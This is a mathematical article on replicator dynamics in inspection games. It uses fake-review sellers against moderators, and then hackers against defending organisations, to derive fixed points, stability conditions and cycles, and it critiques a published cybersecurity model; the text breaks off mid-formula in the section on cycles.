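# Replicator dynamics of attackers and defenders: fixed points, stability and the case where neither side dominates

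## The game, the two rates and the replicator equation

Replicator dynamics is a model from evolutionary game theory, the study of strategic behaviour in large populations whose members mostly copy or inherit what they do. It uses a differential equation in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population's average and shrinks when it earns less. Two populations in conflict, such as tax evaders and auditors, need one equation each. The equations depend on each other because evasion becomes less profitable as auditing increases, and audits find less as evasion falls. The model is used to work out whether the two populations settle and where they end up.

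### Fake reviews and the moderators who check them

In an online marketplace, sellers can post fake reviews of their own products, and moderators can investigate a seller's reviews or let them stand. A fake review brings the seller extra sales worth b and takes effort a. If a moderator catches it, the seller loses p, which covers both the extra sales and any sanction. A check takes the moderator time k, whether or not there is a fake to find. If there is one, the check catches it with probability q, the detection power, and the catch is worth r to the defending side. A seller who stays honest and a moderator who lets reviews stand each get the baseline payoff of zero. Below, "manipulation" means the fake review or any comparable violation, since the mathematics doesn't depend on reviews.

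| Symbol | Meaning | Reference example |
|---|---|---|
| b | benefit of a manipulation | 5 |
| a | effort that a manipulation takes | 1 |
| p | loss when a check catches it (lost benefit plus sanction) | 10 |
| k | cost of a check | 1 |
| q | detection power: probability that a check catches a manipulation that is there | 0.8 |
| r | value of a catch to the defender | 5 |

The values in the last column are round numbers for easy arithmetic and do not come from a real marketplace. They give the following average payoffs. Each cell lists the seller's payoff first and the moderator's second, with the reference values in brackets.

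| | Moderator checks | Moderator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Seller manipulates | b − a − qp, qr − k (−4, 3) | b − a, 0 (4, 0) |
| Seller stays honest | 0, −k (0, −1) | 0, 0 (0, 0) |

A seller gets 5 − 1 = 4 from a fake review that nobody checks. If a moderator checks it, the seller still gets 4 with probability 0.2 but gets 4 − 10 = −6 with probability 0.8, an average of −4. A moderator who checks a manipulator gets 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3 on average.

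The table counts the harm from a fake review as part of r, which is why a moderator who overlooks a fake gets zero. The moderator's choice depends on the difference in payoff between checking and not checking, so a catch is worth any direct reward plus the harm it prevents. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) make this explicit in *Inspection and crime prevention*. Their inspector collects a fine from every violator who gets caught and suffers a loss from every one who escapes, so a catch is worth the fine plus the loss. Their violator, when caught, forfeits the criminal profit and pays the fine, which is the same p as above. A seller's ordinary income drops out for the same reason, since the seller earns it with or without the fake review.

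Game theorists call this structure the inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to violate a rule and the other whether to pay to inspect. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces it to the analysis of arms control and disarmament in the 1960s and describes its later spread to auditing and environmental surveillance. In the early versions by Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn, one party to a treaty wants to break it in secret and the other has to plan its inspections. George Tsebelis later applied the game to crime and policing. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) recounts that he was arguing against the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", the mistake of treating an opponent as a fixed risk, like the weather. A driver who considers only how likely the police are to catch a speeding car makes this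 mistake, because the police decide how often to look partly by how many people speed.

In the reference example, each side's best choice depends on what the other does. None of the four cells of the payoff table is a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. When moderators check, sellers do better to stay honest. When sellers are honest, moderators do better to skip the check and save its cost. Sellers then gain by manipulating, which makes checking worthwhile again.

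An equilibrium does exist in mixed strategies, where each side picks each of its options with some probability. If a moderator checks with probability y, a manipulation earns the seller 4 − 8y on average, which is zero at y = 0.5. If a seller manipulates with probability x, a check earns the moderator 4x − 1 on average, which is zero at x = 0.25. At these values each side is indifferent between its options, so neither can gain by changing alone. No other pair of probabilities is an equilibrium.

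Taken literally, this equilibrium requires a seller to toss a weighted coin, with the weight chosen to make the moderator indifferent. Few people behave like that. Evolutionary game theory uses the same numbers to describe populations. The manipulation rate x becomes the share of sellers who manipulate at a given time, and the checking rate y becomes the share of moderators who check. Each seller either manipulates or doesn't, and each moderator either checks or doesn't. The detection rate qy, which is detection power times checking rate, is the probability that a given manipulation is caught.

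### From imitation to the equation

Suppose that from time to time a seller compares their latest result with that of another seller chosen at random. If the other seller did better, the first copies their behaviour with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, lists this rule as pairwise proportional imitation. Sellers can follow it without knowing x, y or the payoff table, because they only compare their own result with one peer's.

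The manipulation rate can change only when two sellers with different behaviour meet. Honest sellers look at manipulators with frequency x(1 − x), and manipulators look at honest sellers with the same frequency, so the direction of change depends only on how the manipulator fared.

With probability 1 − qy the manipulation went through. It earned b − a, the honest seller earned nothing, and honest sellers therefore switch to manipulation at a rate proportional to b − a. With probability qy a check caught the manipulation, which leaves the manipulator p − (b − a) worse off than the honest seller. Manipulators then switch to honesty at a rate proportional to that amount. Subtracting the outflow from the inflow gives

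dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − qy)(b − a) − qy(p − b + a)].

On multiplying out the square bracket, the two terms in qy(b − a) cancel. What remains is the equation for the attackers:

**dx/dt = x(1 − x)(b − a − qpy)**

The same steps work for moderators. One who does not check has zero. One who checks has r − k if the check catches something, which happens with probability qx, and is down by k otherwise. Copying in the two directions nets out to qx(r − k) − (1 − qx)k, which simplifies to qrx − k, and so

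**dy/dt = y(1 − y)(qrx − k)**

The verbal steps relied on the assumptions that an uncaught manipulation benefits the attacker, that a caught one does not, and that the defender gains overall from checking when there is a manipulation to catch. The formulas hold without these assumptions because, under the proportional rule, switching in one direction minus switching in the other always equals the payoff difference, whether that difference is positive or negative.

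Ishikawa and Fontanari carry out this derivation for perfect detection (q = 1) and no separate effort cost. They start with finite numbers of citizens and inspectors, who compare payoffs from single encounters, and then let both numbers grow without limit. Kolokoltsov and colleagues allow checks to miss, and their individuals compare average payoffs. The attackers' equation is the same in both papers, up to a constant that sets its speed. This is because the probability of switching is proportional to the payoff gap, so luck in single encounters averages out. Kolokoltsov and colleagues have no equation for defenders, because their inspector is a single authority that observes the crime rate and picks the best level of enforcement for it.

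The speed constants reflect how often people in each population compare notes. A population that does so every day moves faster than one that does so every year, but in the same direction. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, one citizen and one inspector reconsider at each step, so a small population of inspectors changes faster than a large population of citizens. Their second equation therefore includes a factor for the ratio of the two population sizes. The equations above set both constants to one, which affects the path the system takes between pairs of rates but not which pairs are at rest.

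### What the equation means, and who wrote it first

Each equation multiplies two parts. The last bracket is the payoff advantage of one behaviour over the other, and its sign determines whether the rate rises or falls. The factor in front, x(1 − x) or y(1 − y), measures how often people with different behaviour meet. It is largest when the population splits evenly and zero when everyone does the same thing. A new behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first, even when its payoff is high, because hardly anyone has seen it yet.

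A manipulator earns b − a − qpy and an honest seller earns zero, so the average payoff among sellers is x(b − a − qpy). The manipulator's payoff exceeds this average by (1 − x)(b − a − qpy). Under the attackers' equation, therefore, a strategy's share grows in proportion to the share itself and to its payoff advantage over the population average. This more general form of the rule is the replicator equation, which works for any number of strategies.

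The replicator equation comes from biology. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed that a mix of behaviours in an animal population should persist if any small group that deviates from it does worse than the rest. Their criterion identified candidate resting states but did not describe how a population would move towards or away from them. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, let the number of animals with each behaviour grow at a rate equal to its payoff, and derived the equation for how each behaviour's share of the population changes. They also pointed out that the mathematics is the same whether successful individuals have more offspring or others switch to what works. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, call the second interpretation cultural evolution, which fits sellers and moderators.

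Sandholm attributes the equation's name to Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund, who followed Richard Dawkins's use of the term "replicator". Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, note that the equation had appeared earlier, without that name, in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks, and that John Nash had already sketched a population interpretation of his equilibrium in an unpublished part of his thesis. Their survey also gives the two-population version used here. The equation appears in computer science too, because some learning algorithms follow it.

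The equation depends on the imitation rule. If people compare average payoffs and always copy the better behaviour, however small the difference, each rate still moves towards the behaviour with the higher average payoff, but its speed no longer depends on the size of the difference. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that the replicator equation also results if people switch only out of dissatisfaction with their own payoff, or only because of the success of the person they observe, as long as the chance of switching is linear in that payoff.

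### Two starting points by hand

With the reference values the equations become

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4 − 8y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(4x − 1).

If half of the sellers manipulate and a fifth of the moderators check, then x = 0.5 and y = 0.2. For the sellers, x(1 − x) is 0.25 and the payoff bracket is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, so dx/dt = 0.6. For the moderators, y(1 − y) is 0.16 and the bracket is 2 − 1 = 1, so dy/dt = 0.16. Both rates rise, and after 0.1 units of time x is about 0.56 and y is about 0.216. Manipulation is still spreading because checks are rare, and checking has begun to spread because so many checks find manipulation.

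If few sellers manipulate and many moderators check, with x = 0.1 and y = 0.8, the sellers' bracket is 4 − 6.4 = −2.4, so dx/dt = 0.09 × (−2.4) = −0.216. The moderators' bracket is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so dy/dt = 0.16 × (−0.6) = −0.096. Both x and y fall, to about 0.078 and 0.79 after a tenth of a unit of time. Sellers are giving up manipulation because checking is heavy, and moderators are checking less because most checks find honest sellers.

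The signs depend only on two thresholds. Manipulation spreads when fewer than half of the moderators check, and checking spreads when more than a quarter of the sellers manipulate.

### Fixed points and kinds of stability

A fixed point is a pair of rates (x, y) at which neither rate changes. Because each equation is a product, a population's rate stops changing when everyone in it uses the same strategy or when its two strategies have equal payoffs. The reference example has five fixed points. Four are corners, where each population uses a single strategy. The fifth is an interior point at x = 0.25 and y = 0.5, where both populations are mixed, and it is the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table.

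Every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point, but a fixed point need not be a Nash equilibrium. For example, the corner at which all sellers manipulate and no moderator checks is not a Nash equilibrium, because a single moderator who checked would earn 3 per encounter instead of nothing. It is still a fixed point, because strategies spread by imitation and there is no checking moderator to imitate.

Resting at a point is also a weak property, since real populations get knocked about. A newspaper story about fake reviews might scare some sellers into honesty for a week and push x from 0.25 down to 0.2. Whether the system returns is a question of stability, for which Hofbauer and Sigmund give the standard definitions. A fixed point is stable if the system stays as close to it as one likes, provided that it starts close enough. A fixed point is attracting if every start in some neighbourhood leads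 to it in the long run. If it has both properties it is asymptotically stable, and the system comes back after any small disturbance. (Older papers can confuse on this point: Taylor and Jonker use the bare word "stable" for points towards which all nearby paths converge.)

Two other kinds of fixed point matter for attackers and defenders. A saddle attracts from some directions and repels in others, as the corner with no manipulation and no checking does. If a few moderators start checking there while all sellers are honest, they pay for checks that find nothing, and y falls back toward 0 at a rate of about 1 per unit of time. If a few sellers start to manipulate while nobody checks, each earns 4 more than an honest seller, and x grows at a rate of about 4.

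The remaining kind of fixed point is the centre, which is surrounded by closed cycles. After a disturbance, the system keeps circling the point without moving closer or drifting away, so a centre is stable but not asymptotically stable. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that the interior fixed point of the inspection game is a centre and that all four corners are saddles. This holds for payoffs like those of the reference example, but with other costs one of the corners can be asymptotically stable.

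### Assumptions behind the equations

The equations treat x and y as smooth quantities, which requires very large populations. Hofbauer and Sigmund require either that the population be infinite or that the rates be averages over many copies of the population. Sandholm is more encouraging for practical use, noting that the equation approximates a large finite population very well over a limited time. If a marketplace has a hundred thousand sellers but only thirty moderators, one moderator's change of mind moves y by more than three percentage points, so chance starts to matter.

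Encounters are also random, so every seller faces the same probability y of a check, regardless of past behavior. Actual moderators would surely look first at new accounts with a sudden run of five-star reviews. If this targeting works, manipulators face more checks than the average seller, and the detection rate is higher than q times the overall checking rate.

Each side has a fixed list of two strategies. Imitation cannot add to the list because players can only copy behaviour that someone already shows. If a seller discovers that refunding real buyers produces glowing reviews that no check can fault, the model does not include that strategy, and the modeller would have to add it and its payoffs by hand.

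The model also holds the six payoffs constant, both over time and as manipulation becomes more or less common. This is doubtful for fake reviews, since buyers who expect fakes stop trusting reviews, which should lower b. Kolokoltsov and colleagues relax the assumption by adding a social discomfort to breaking the rule, which is strong while few people break it and fades as violations become common. This allows two effects that constant payoffs rule out. Two societies with the same fines can settle at very different crime rates because their histories differ. And if an authority lets fines slip below a critical level, crime jumps, and restoring the old fine does not undo the jump.

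Nobody in the model has foresight. Sellers react to the latest results and do not anticipate that a surge in fakes will lead to more checks. This assumption seems fair for a crowd of small sellers but is less convincing for the platform, which employs people to think ahead. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also study an inspector who plans enforcement over time, taking into account its effect on future crime.

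The moderators' equation as a whole is also open to doubt, because on most platforms a manager would probably decide how much checking takes place, rather than moderators copying their colleagues. Imitation fits better when there are many independent defenders, such as small shops that each decide whether to screen their own reviews and watch how their neighbours do. Where one authority sets y, the equation is at best a rough description of an organisation that expands checking when it is worthwhile and cuts it when it is not.

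The payoff table also has two simplifications. All members of a population have the same costs and benefits, and there are no false alarms, so a check never accuses an honest seller. The literature on inspection games covers false alarms as a second error rate, in addition to the probability 1 − q of missing a violation.

### Catches and manipulations

An outside observer of the marketplace cannot see x directly, only the number of catches. A catch requires a seller who manipulates, a moderator who checks, and a check that works, so the share of encounters that end in a catch is qxy. At the interior fixed point of the reference example, with x = 0.25 and y = 0.5, this share is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1. A transparency report would show that 10% of encounters ended in a catch, while 25% contained a manipulation. The missing 15% consist of manipulations that no moderator checked (12.5% of all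 encounters) and manipulations that a check missed (2.5%).

No fixed factor can correct the published figure either. The same 10% results if 12.5% of sellers manipulate and every moderator checks, or if half of the sellers manipulate and a quarter of the moderators check.

An observer who also knows the number of checks can estimate x better. Catches divided by checks equal qx, which is 20% at the interior fixed point, and dividing by q recovers the true 25%. But the detection power q is hard to learn from operations alone because a missed manipulation leaves no record. Somebody would have to plant fakes and count how many the moderators find. The checks must also be random, because moderators who pick suspicious sellers will have a hit rate well above qx.

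The trend in catches can mislead even more than their level. Suppose x = 0.2 and y = 0.49. Fewer than half of the moderators check, so manipulation is growing by about 6% per unit of time. Too few sellers manipulate to make checking worthwhile, so the checking rate is falling by about 10%. The number of catches, which is proportional to xy, therefore falls by about 4%. A platform that used its catch count to measure the problem would report progress while manipulation grew. The opposite happens at x = 0.6 and y = 0.52, where manipulation has just begun to decline but catches are rising steeply because moderators are rapidly taking up checking.

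In one respect, this error does not affect the sellers and moderators in the model, because they respond to their own payoffs and those of their peers, which depend on the true rates whether or not anyone knows them. Kolokoltsov and colleagues, by contrast, have to assume that their inspector can see the crime rate and so respond to it.

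## Which side wins under which costs

In the reference example, all four corners are saddles. A short calculation at each corner shows which other costs would make it asymptotically stable, so that both populations settle there.

### The four corners

Suppose nobody manipulates or checks, and then a few sellers try a fake review. While x and y are both close to zero, the attackers' equation is approximately dx/dt = (b − a)x, so the group of manipulators grows or shrinks exponentially at the rate b − a. If a few moderators start to check, the defenders' equation is approximately dy/dt = −ky, so their group shrinks at the rate k. The eigenvalues of this corner are b − a and −k, each of which is the growth rate of a small disturbance in one direction. If both are negative, every small disturbance dies out and the corner is asymptotically stable. If one is positive and the other negative, the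 corner is a saddle.

Hofbauer and Sigmund show that each eigenvalue at a corner is also a payoff difference. The rate b − a is what a lone manipulator gains over the honest sellers, and −k is what a lone checker gains over the other moderators. A corner is asymptotically stable if a lone deviator in either population would earn less than the rest of that population. Such a corner is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that each side's strategy is the only best reply to the other's. Only strict Nash equilibria can be asymptotically stable in two-population replicator dynamics, so the four corners are the only candidates.

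| Corner (x, y) | Sellers' eigenvalue | Moderators' eigenvalue | Stable if | Reference example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): no manipulation, no checking | b − a | −k | b < a | 4, −1 |
| (1, 0): all manipulate, nobody checks | a − b | qr − k | b > a and k > qr | −4, 3 |
| (1, 1): all manipulate, all check | qp − (b − a) | k − qr | b − a > qp and k < qr | 4, −3 |
| (0, 1): no manipulation, all check | b − a − qp | k | never | −4, 1 |

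At most one of these corners is stable for any given set of costs. None is stable if 0 < b − a < qp and 0 < k < qr. Manipulation is then worthwhile against a moderator who lets reviews stand but not against one who checks, and checking is worthwhile against a manipulator.

If a corner is stable, the populations converge to it from every starting point at which both are mixed. If k > qr, for example, a check loses money even when every seller manipulates. Checking therefore declines at any manipulation rate, and once it is rare enough, manipulation takes over. In the other two cases, the sellers have a strategy that is better whatever the moderators do, and the moderators adapt to it. How often the members of each population compare payoffs affects only the speed of convergence, because a speed constant multiplies an eigenvalue without changing its sign.

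The condition b < a does not depend on p or q. In this model, even the heaviest sanction and the most accurate check cannot make a marketplace without manipulation stable, because moderators stop checking when there is nothing to find. A change that makes unchecked fakes unprofitable can make it stable. For example, a platform could accept reviews only from verified buyers, which raises a, or buyers could stop trusting reviews, which lowers b.

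### Lowering detection power

Detection power q can fall without any decision by the platform, for example when sellers find people who write more convincing fakes. A check deters a seller only if q exceeds (b − a)/p, which is 0.4 in the reference example, and it can repay its cost only if q exceeds k/r, which is 0.2.

| Detection power q | Stable corner | Manipulation rate x | Checking rate y | Detection rate qy | Catches per encounter qxy |
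|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | all manipulate, all check | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | all manipulate, nobody checks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows without a stable corner give the values at the interior fixed point, which the system circles without settling there.

As q falls from 0.8 towards 0.4, the interior point moves from (0.25, 0.5) towards (0.5, 1), so manipulation and checking both become more common. The detection rate at that point stays at 0.4, because sellers are indifferent only when their expected loss, qpy, equals the net benefit of 4. More frequent checking offsets the fall in q until q reaches 0.4, when every moderator is checking.

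When q is between 0.2 and 0.4, every seller manipulates and every moderator checks, and this continues indefinitely. At q = 0.3, for example, a manipulator who faces a check earns 4 − 3 = 1 on average, and a check earns the moderator 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so nobody gains by stopping. Below 0.2, a check costs more than it brings in even when every seller manipulates, so moderators stop checking and sellers manipulate without risk.

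The long-run outcome changes abruptly at each threshold. Just above q = 0.4 the manipulation rate oscillates around a value near one half, and just below it the rate approaches one. At q = 0.2 a slight loss of detection power cuts the long-run detection rate from 20% to zero. The new outcome can take a while to arrive, however. At q = 0.39 the sellers' eigenvalue in the permanent contest is only −0.1, so the last honest sellers disappear a tenth as fast as at q = 0.3.

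The catch count is also misleading here. It rises from 10% to 30% of encounters as q falls from 0.8 to 0.3, but is zero at q = 0.1, where every seller manipulates.

The contest is permanent only if k/r is smaller than (b − a)/p. If a check cost the moderator 3 instead of 1, it could break even only above q = 0.6, and moderators would give up checking at detection powers that still deter sellers. If p were smaller than b − a, the deterrence threshold would be above 1, and even a perfect check would not deter a seller.

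### Checking that pays for itself

Full checking with no manipulation is never stable in the table, because the moderators' eigenvalue at that point is k, the positive amount a moderator saves by no longer checking.

That changes if a check brings the moderator some benefit g whether or not it finds a fake. The platform might pay a flat fee per check, or the same look at an account might turn up billing errors. The defenders' equation becomes

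dy/dt = y(1 − y)(qrx + g − k),

and the moderators' eigenvalue at this corner becomes k − g. If g exceeds k, checking pays at every manipulation rate, so all moderators end up checking. Manipulation then dies out as long as b − a < qp. In the reference example, g = 1.5 gives eigenvalues of −4 and −0.5.

A fee moves the cost of checking to the platform. The platform has to keep paying even when checks find nothing, which is when it might cut their budget. If the fee drops far enough that g falls below k, the corner is no longer stable.

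### False alarms

So far a check has never accused an honest seller. Let f be the false-alarm probability, the chance that a check of an honest seller ends in an accusation. Suppose that a wrongly accused seller loses the same p as a caught manipulator, and that each false alarm costs the defender an amount L, for instance in appeals and lost business. The equations become

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[b − a − (q − f)py] and

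dy/dt = y(1 − y)[(qr + fL)x − (k + fL)].

With f = 0.1 and L = 5, the brackets are 4 − 7y and 4.5x − 1.5. The interior fixed point moves from (0.25, 0.5) to (1/3, 0.57), so manipulation and checking both increase. Moderators lose more on each honest seller they check, so they need to meet more manipulators to break even. Honesty no longer guarantees that a seller avoids the sanction. The gap between the two risks, q − f, is what deters manipulation, and a smaller gap requires more checks for the same deterrence.

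At the new interior point, 15.2% of encounters end in a correct accusation and 3.8% in a false one. One accusation in five is therefore false, even though checking an honest seller produces a false accusation only one time in ten.

False alarms also widen the range of detection power that produces a permanent contest. A check now deters only if q − f exceeds 0.4, so the upper limit of the range rises to 0.5. The lower limit is still 0.2, because at that corner no honest sellers are left to accuse. A stricter check that raises q and f by the same amount deters no better and harms more honest sellers.

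### The sign test for interior points

Corners have simple eigenvalues because each population's disturbance there grows or shrinks on its own. At an interior point, the two disturbances drive each other. The general two-by-two case can be written as

dx/dt = x(1 − x)F(y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)G(x),

where F(y) is the payoff advantage of manipulating when a share y of defenders checks, and G(x) is the payoff advantage of checking when a share x of attackers manipulates. Both are straight lines. In the reference example F(y) = 4 − 8y and G(x) = 4x − 1.

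Both advantages are zero at an interior fixed point. If x changes slightly while y is fixed, F(y) and dx/dt remain zero, because a seller's payoff does not depend on how many other sellers manipulate. The same holds for moderators. To first order, dx/dt therefore responds only to changes in y, and dy/dt only to changes in x. The strengths of these responses, or cross-effects, are x(1 − x) times the slope of F and y(1 − y) times the slope of G, both taken at the fixed point.

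The diagonal entries of the matrix are the direct effects of each rate on itself, and both are zero. Their sum, the trace, equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues are +λ and −λ, where λ² is the product of the two cross-effects, and they cannot both be negative. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, proves a similar pairing for any number of strategies and compares the motion to that of a particle in an incompressible fluid, so a patch of starting points can stretch and bend but cannot shrink onto an interior point.

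If the cross-effects have opposite signs, as in the inspection game, λ² is negative and the eigenvalues are imaginary, which corresponds to circling without growth or decay. In the reference example the cross-effects are −1.5 and 1, so λ² = −1.5. Imaginary eigenvalues do not prove in general that a nonlinear system has closed cycles, but Hofbauer also gives a quantity that stays constant along every path in the two-by-two case, so the point is a centre. His example is Richard Dawkins's "battle of the sexes", in which males are faithful or philander and females are fast or insist on a long courtship.

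If the cross-effects have the same sign, λ² is positive, so one eigenvalue is positive and the other is negative. The interior point is then a saddle, and two opposite corners are asymptotically stable. Almost every path ends at one of these corners. Which one depends on the starting point, so the costs alone don't determine the winner.

The corner conditions and the saddle do not depend on the proportional imitation rule. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that strict Nash equilibria stay asymptotically stable under any rule that gives higher-payoff strategies higher growth rates. Hofbauer finds that, except in degenerate cases, such rules only multiply the eigenvalues at an interior point by a common factor, so a saddle stays a saddle. A centre may not stay a centre, because small nonlinear terms, which do not affect the eigenvalues, can turn its closed cycles into spirals.

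### A model of cyberattack and defence

*Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-population equation to hackers and the organisations they target. In the notation above, an attack costs a and brings b if it succeeds, while a defence costs k and stops an attack with probability q. A successful attack costs the target an asset worth w. A target that defends and escapes a breach earns g. The basic version has no sanction, so a stopped attacker loses only the benefit b.

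| Gain over doing nothing | If the other side does nothing | If the other side acts |
|---|---|---|
| From attacking | b − a | (1 − q)b − a |
| From defending | g − k | q(g + w) − k |

Bashir and colleagues assume that b > a and g > k, so both gains in the middle column are positive. The outcome then depends on the signs of the two gains in the right-hand column, which are the gains from attacking and defending against an active opponent. If both are positive, permanent attack and defence is stable. If only the gain from defending is positive, the result is defence without attack, and if only the gain from attacking is positive, the result is attack without defence. If both are negative, defence without attack and attack without defence are both stable.

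In 100,000 games with parameters drawn at random within these limits, permanent attack and defence was the most common stable outcome, at 39.8% of games, followed by defence without attack. There was one stable outcome in 98.4% of the games and two in the other 1.6%. Two stable outcomes are rare because they require both a weak defence and a barely profitable attack. The limits also include k < g ≤ w, so defending under attack can fail to be worthwhile only if q is below one half. Such a weak defence can make attacks unprofitable only if the effort a exceeds half of the benefit b.

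The journal version, *Co-evolutionary dynamics of attack and defence in cybersecurity* (2026), repeats the 39.8% figure and adds that over 80% of the games converge to a stable boundary equilibrium. Under the limits of the 2025 version, that share would be 100%, because every combination of signs leaves at least one stable corner.

The 39.8% figure describes the sampled games, not the probability of permanent conflict in the real world. It is also sensitive to the attacker's costs. When Bashir and colleagues add an expected fine of 0.1 for every attack, successful or not, defence without attack becomes the most common outcome. The fine is equivalent to raising the attacker's cost a by 0.1, on a scale where the most valuable asset is worth 1.

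Two of their interpretations do not follow from the model. They conclude that running an unsecured system is inadvisable because none of the games ended with neither attack nor defence, but the assumptions b > a and g > k exclude that outcome before the sampling starts. They also report that defence without attack becomes less frequent when q rises above 0.9, and attribute this to the high cost of a perfect defence, but the model does not link q to k. Under their assumptions, defence without attack is stable whenever a > (1 − q)b. This condition is easier to satisfy as q rises and always holds at q = 1, so the decline must come from how they sampled or counted the games.

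### Why their interior point is a saddle

Bashir and colleagues call the interior point a potential stable equilibrium, but its eigenvalues cannot both have negative real parts because the trace is zero. They print one example, with eigenvalues of +0.0415 and −0.0415, which is a saddle, and leave the general case to simulation.

When there are no attacks, the gain from defending is g − k, which is positive by assumption. An interior point exists only if this gain reaches zero at some attack rate between 0 and 1, so the gain must fall as attacks become more common. The gain from attacking always falls as defence becomes more common. Both cross-effects are therefore negative, and by the sign test every interior point in the model is a saddle.

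Suppose b = 0.5, a = 0.45, q = 0.2, g = 0.5, w = 0.5 and k = 0.35, which all lie within their limits. The gain from attacking is 0.05 − 0.1y and the gain from defending is 0.15 − 0.3x, so the interior point is (0.5, 0.5). If 60% of attackers attack and 40% of targets defend, attacks spread and defence declines until nobody defends. If 40% attack and 60% defend, attacks die out. If both rates start at 40%, both rise at first, but defence grows three times as fast. Defence passes 50% while attacks are still below 50%, after which attacks decline and the defenders win.

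In Bashir and colleagues' model, a rise in attacks can discourage defence, which is strange and results from a single payoff. They describe g as the benefit of not being breached, but they give zero to an undefended target that nobody attacks, although it has not been breached either. If that target also received g, defending without an attack would gain −k, and defending under attack would still gain q(g + w) − k. The model would then be the inspection game with r = g + w. The conditions for permanent attack and defence would not change, so the 39.8% would stand. But defence without attack would never be stable, and the games in which it was the only stable outcome would cycle. The original payoffs make sense if defending has a value of its own, such as cheaper insurance or more trust from customers. Bashir and colleagues therefore assume that checking is worthwhile for every organisation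 even without an attack.

Their printed condition for defence without attack to be stable also contains a sign error. It requires the cost of an attack to exceed b(1 + q), but their table of eigenvalues gives b(1 − q). The printed condition cannot hold, because they assume that a is smaller than b. Their simulations often found this outcome, so the error seems to be confined to the text.

*Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, uses the same basic payoffs and prints the condition correctly. In one of its examples, b = 0.24, a = 0.18 and q = 0.54. The cost a is above b(1 − q) (0.11) but below b(1 + q) (0.37), and the simulation favours defence without attack, as the corrected condition predicts.

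The follow-up also varies q in a simulated population of 100 with b = 0.90, a = 0.41, g = 0.79, k = 0.20 and w = 0.98. For these values, the corner conditions predict attack without defence below q = 0.11, a permanent contest between 0.11 and 0.54, and defence without attack above 0.54. In the simulation, attacks dominate below 0.3, decline gradually between 0.3 and 0.5, and vanish above roughly 0.55. The upper threshold is close to the predicted one, although chance blurs the transition in a finite population. In the marketplace example, the populations cycle above the corresponding threshold because checking there costs more than it returns.

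### What the incident data can test

Bashir and colleagues say real incidents confirm their model. They report that small organisations are targeted more than large ones, that attacks concentrate on organisations with low to medium digital intensity, and that organisations with strong prevention, detection and recovery suffer fewer successful attacks.

Their data come from *An exploratory study of organizational cyber resilience, its precursors and outcomes* (Tsen, Ko and Slapnicar, 2022), which collected 1,145 publicly known cyberattacks. The collection includes only organisations that were attacked, so it can show what share of the victims were small, but not the risk to a small organisation, which also depends on how many small organisations were never attacked. If 90% of all organisations were small and 70% of the victims were, small organisations would make up most of the victims and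 still be at lower risk than large ones. The collection also omits attacks that never became public, and organisations tend to keep attacks secret.

Surveys that include organisations without incidents avoid the first of these problems. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 69% of large and 65% of medium businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, compared with 46% of small and 42% of micro businesses. Bashir and colleagues report the opposite. The survey removes one of the observations they count as support, but it does not refute their equations, because a large firm may offer attackers a bigger b, has more employees who can receive a fraudulent email, and is probably better at noticing one.

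The finding on prevention is more solid, but it doesn't test the model's prediction that attackers stay away when defence is common and effective. Among the attacked organisations, Tsen and colleagues find that stronger prevention, detection and recovery go with less severe breaches and fewer investigations or penalties, while dedicated security roles and formal frameworks show no such relation. This supports the assumption that a good defence limits the damage once an attack is under way. But the data cover only attacks that happened, so they can't show whether defence deterred others. Testing that would require attack and defence rates for comparable organisations over several years, ideally around a change in the cost of defending or in the chance that a defence works.

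## When neither side dominates: cycles around a mixed fixed point

Every corner is a saddle with the costs in the reference example, so neither population ends up using a single strategy. The two rates circle the interior fixed point without settling on it. The position of this point is the source of a long dispute in political science and criminology about whether heavier penalties reduce crime.

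### The interior fixed point and its costs

The manipulation rate stops changing when a fake review earns exactly as much as honesty, which requires b − a = qpy. The checking rate stops changing when a check exactly repays its cost, which requires qrx = k. Solving for the two rates gives the interior fixed point:

x* = k/(qr) and y* = (b − a)/(qp)

With the reference values, x* is 1/4 and y* is 1/2. Apart from the detection power q, which appears in both formulas, each rate depends only on the other side's payoffs. The moderators' cost k and reward r determine how many sellers manipulate, because x* is the share of manipulating sellers at which a moderator gains nothing by switching. The sellers' payoffs b, a and p determine how many moderators check.

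| Change to the reference example | x* | y* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% |
| Loss p when caught rises from 10 to 20 | 25% | 25% |
| Effort a of a manipulation rises from 1 to 3 | 25% | 25% |
| Cost k of a check falls from 1 to 0.5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Value r of a catch rises from 5 to 10 | 12.5% | 50% |

Near the fixed point, the eigenvalues are imaginary and have the form ±iω, where

ω² = k(b − a)(1 − x*)(1 − y*).

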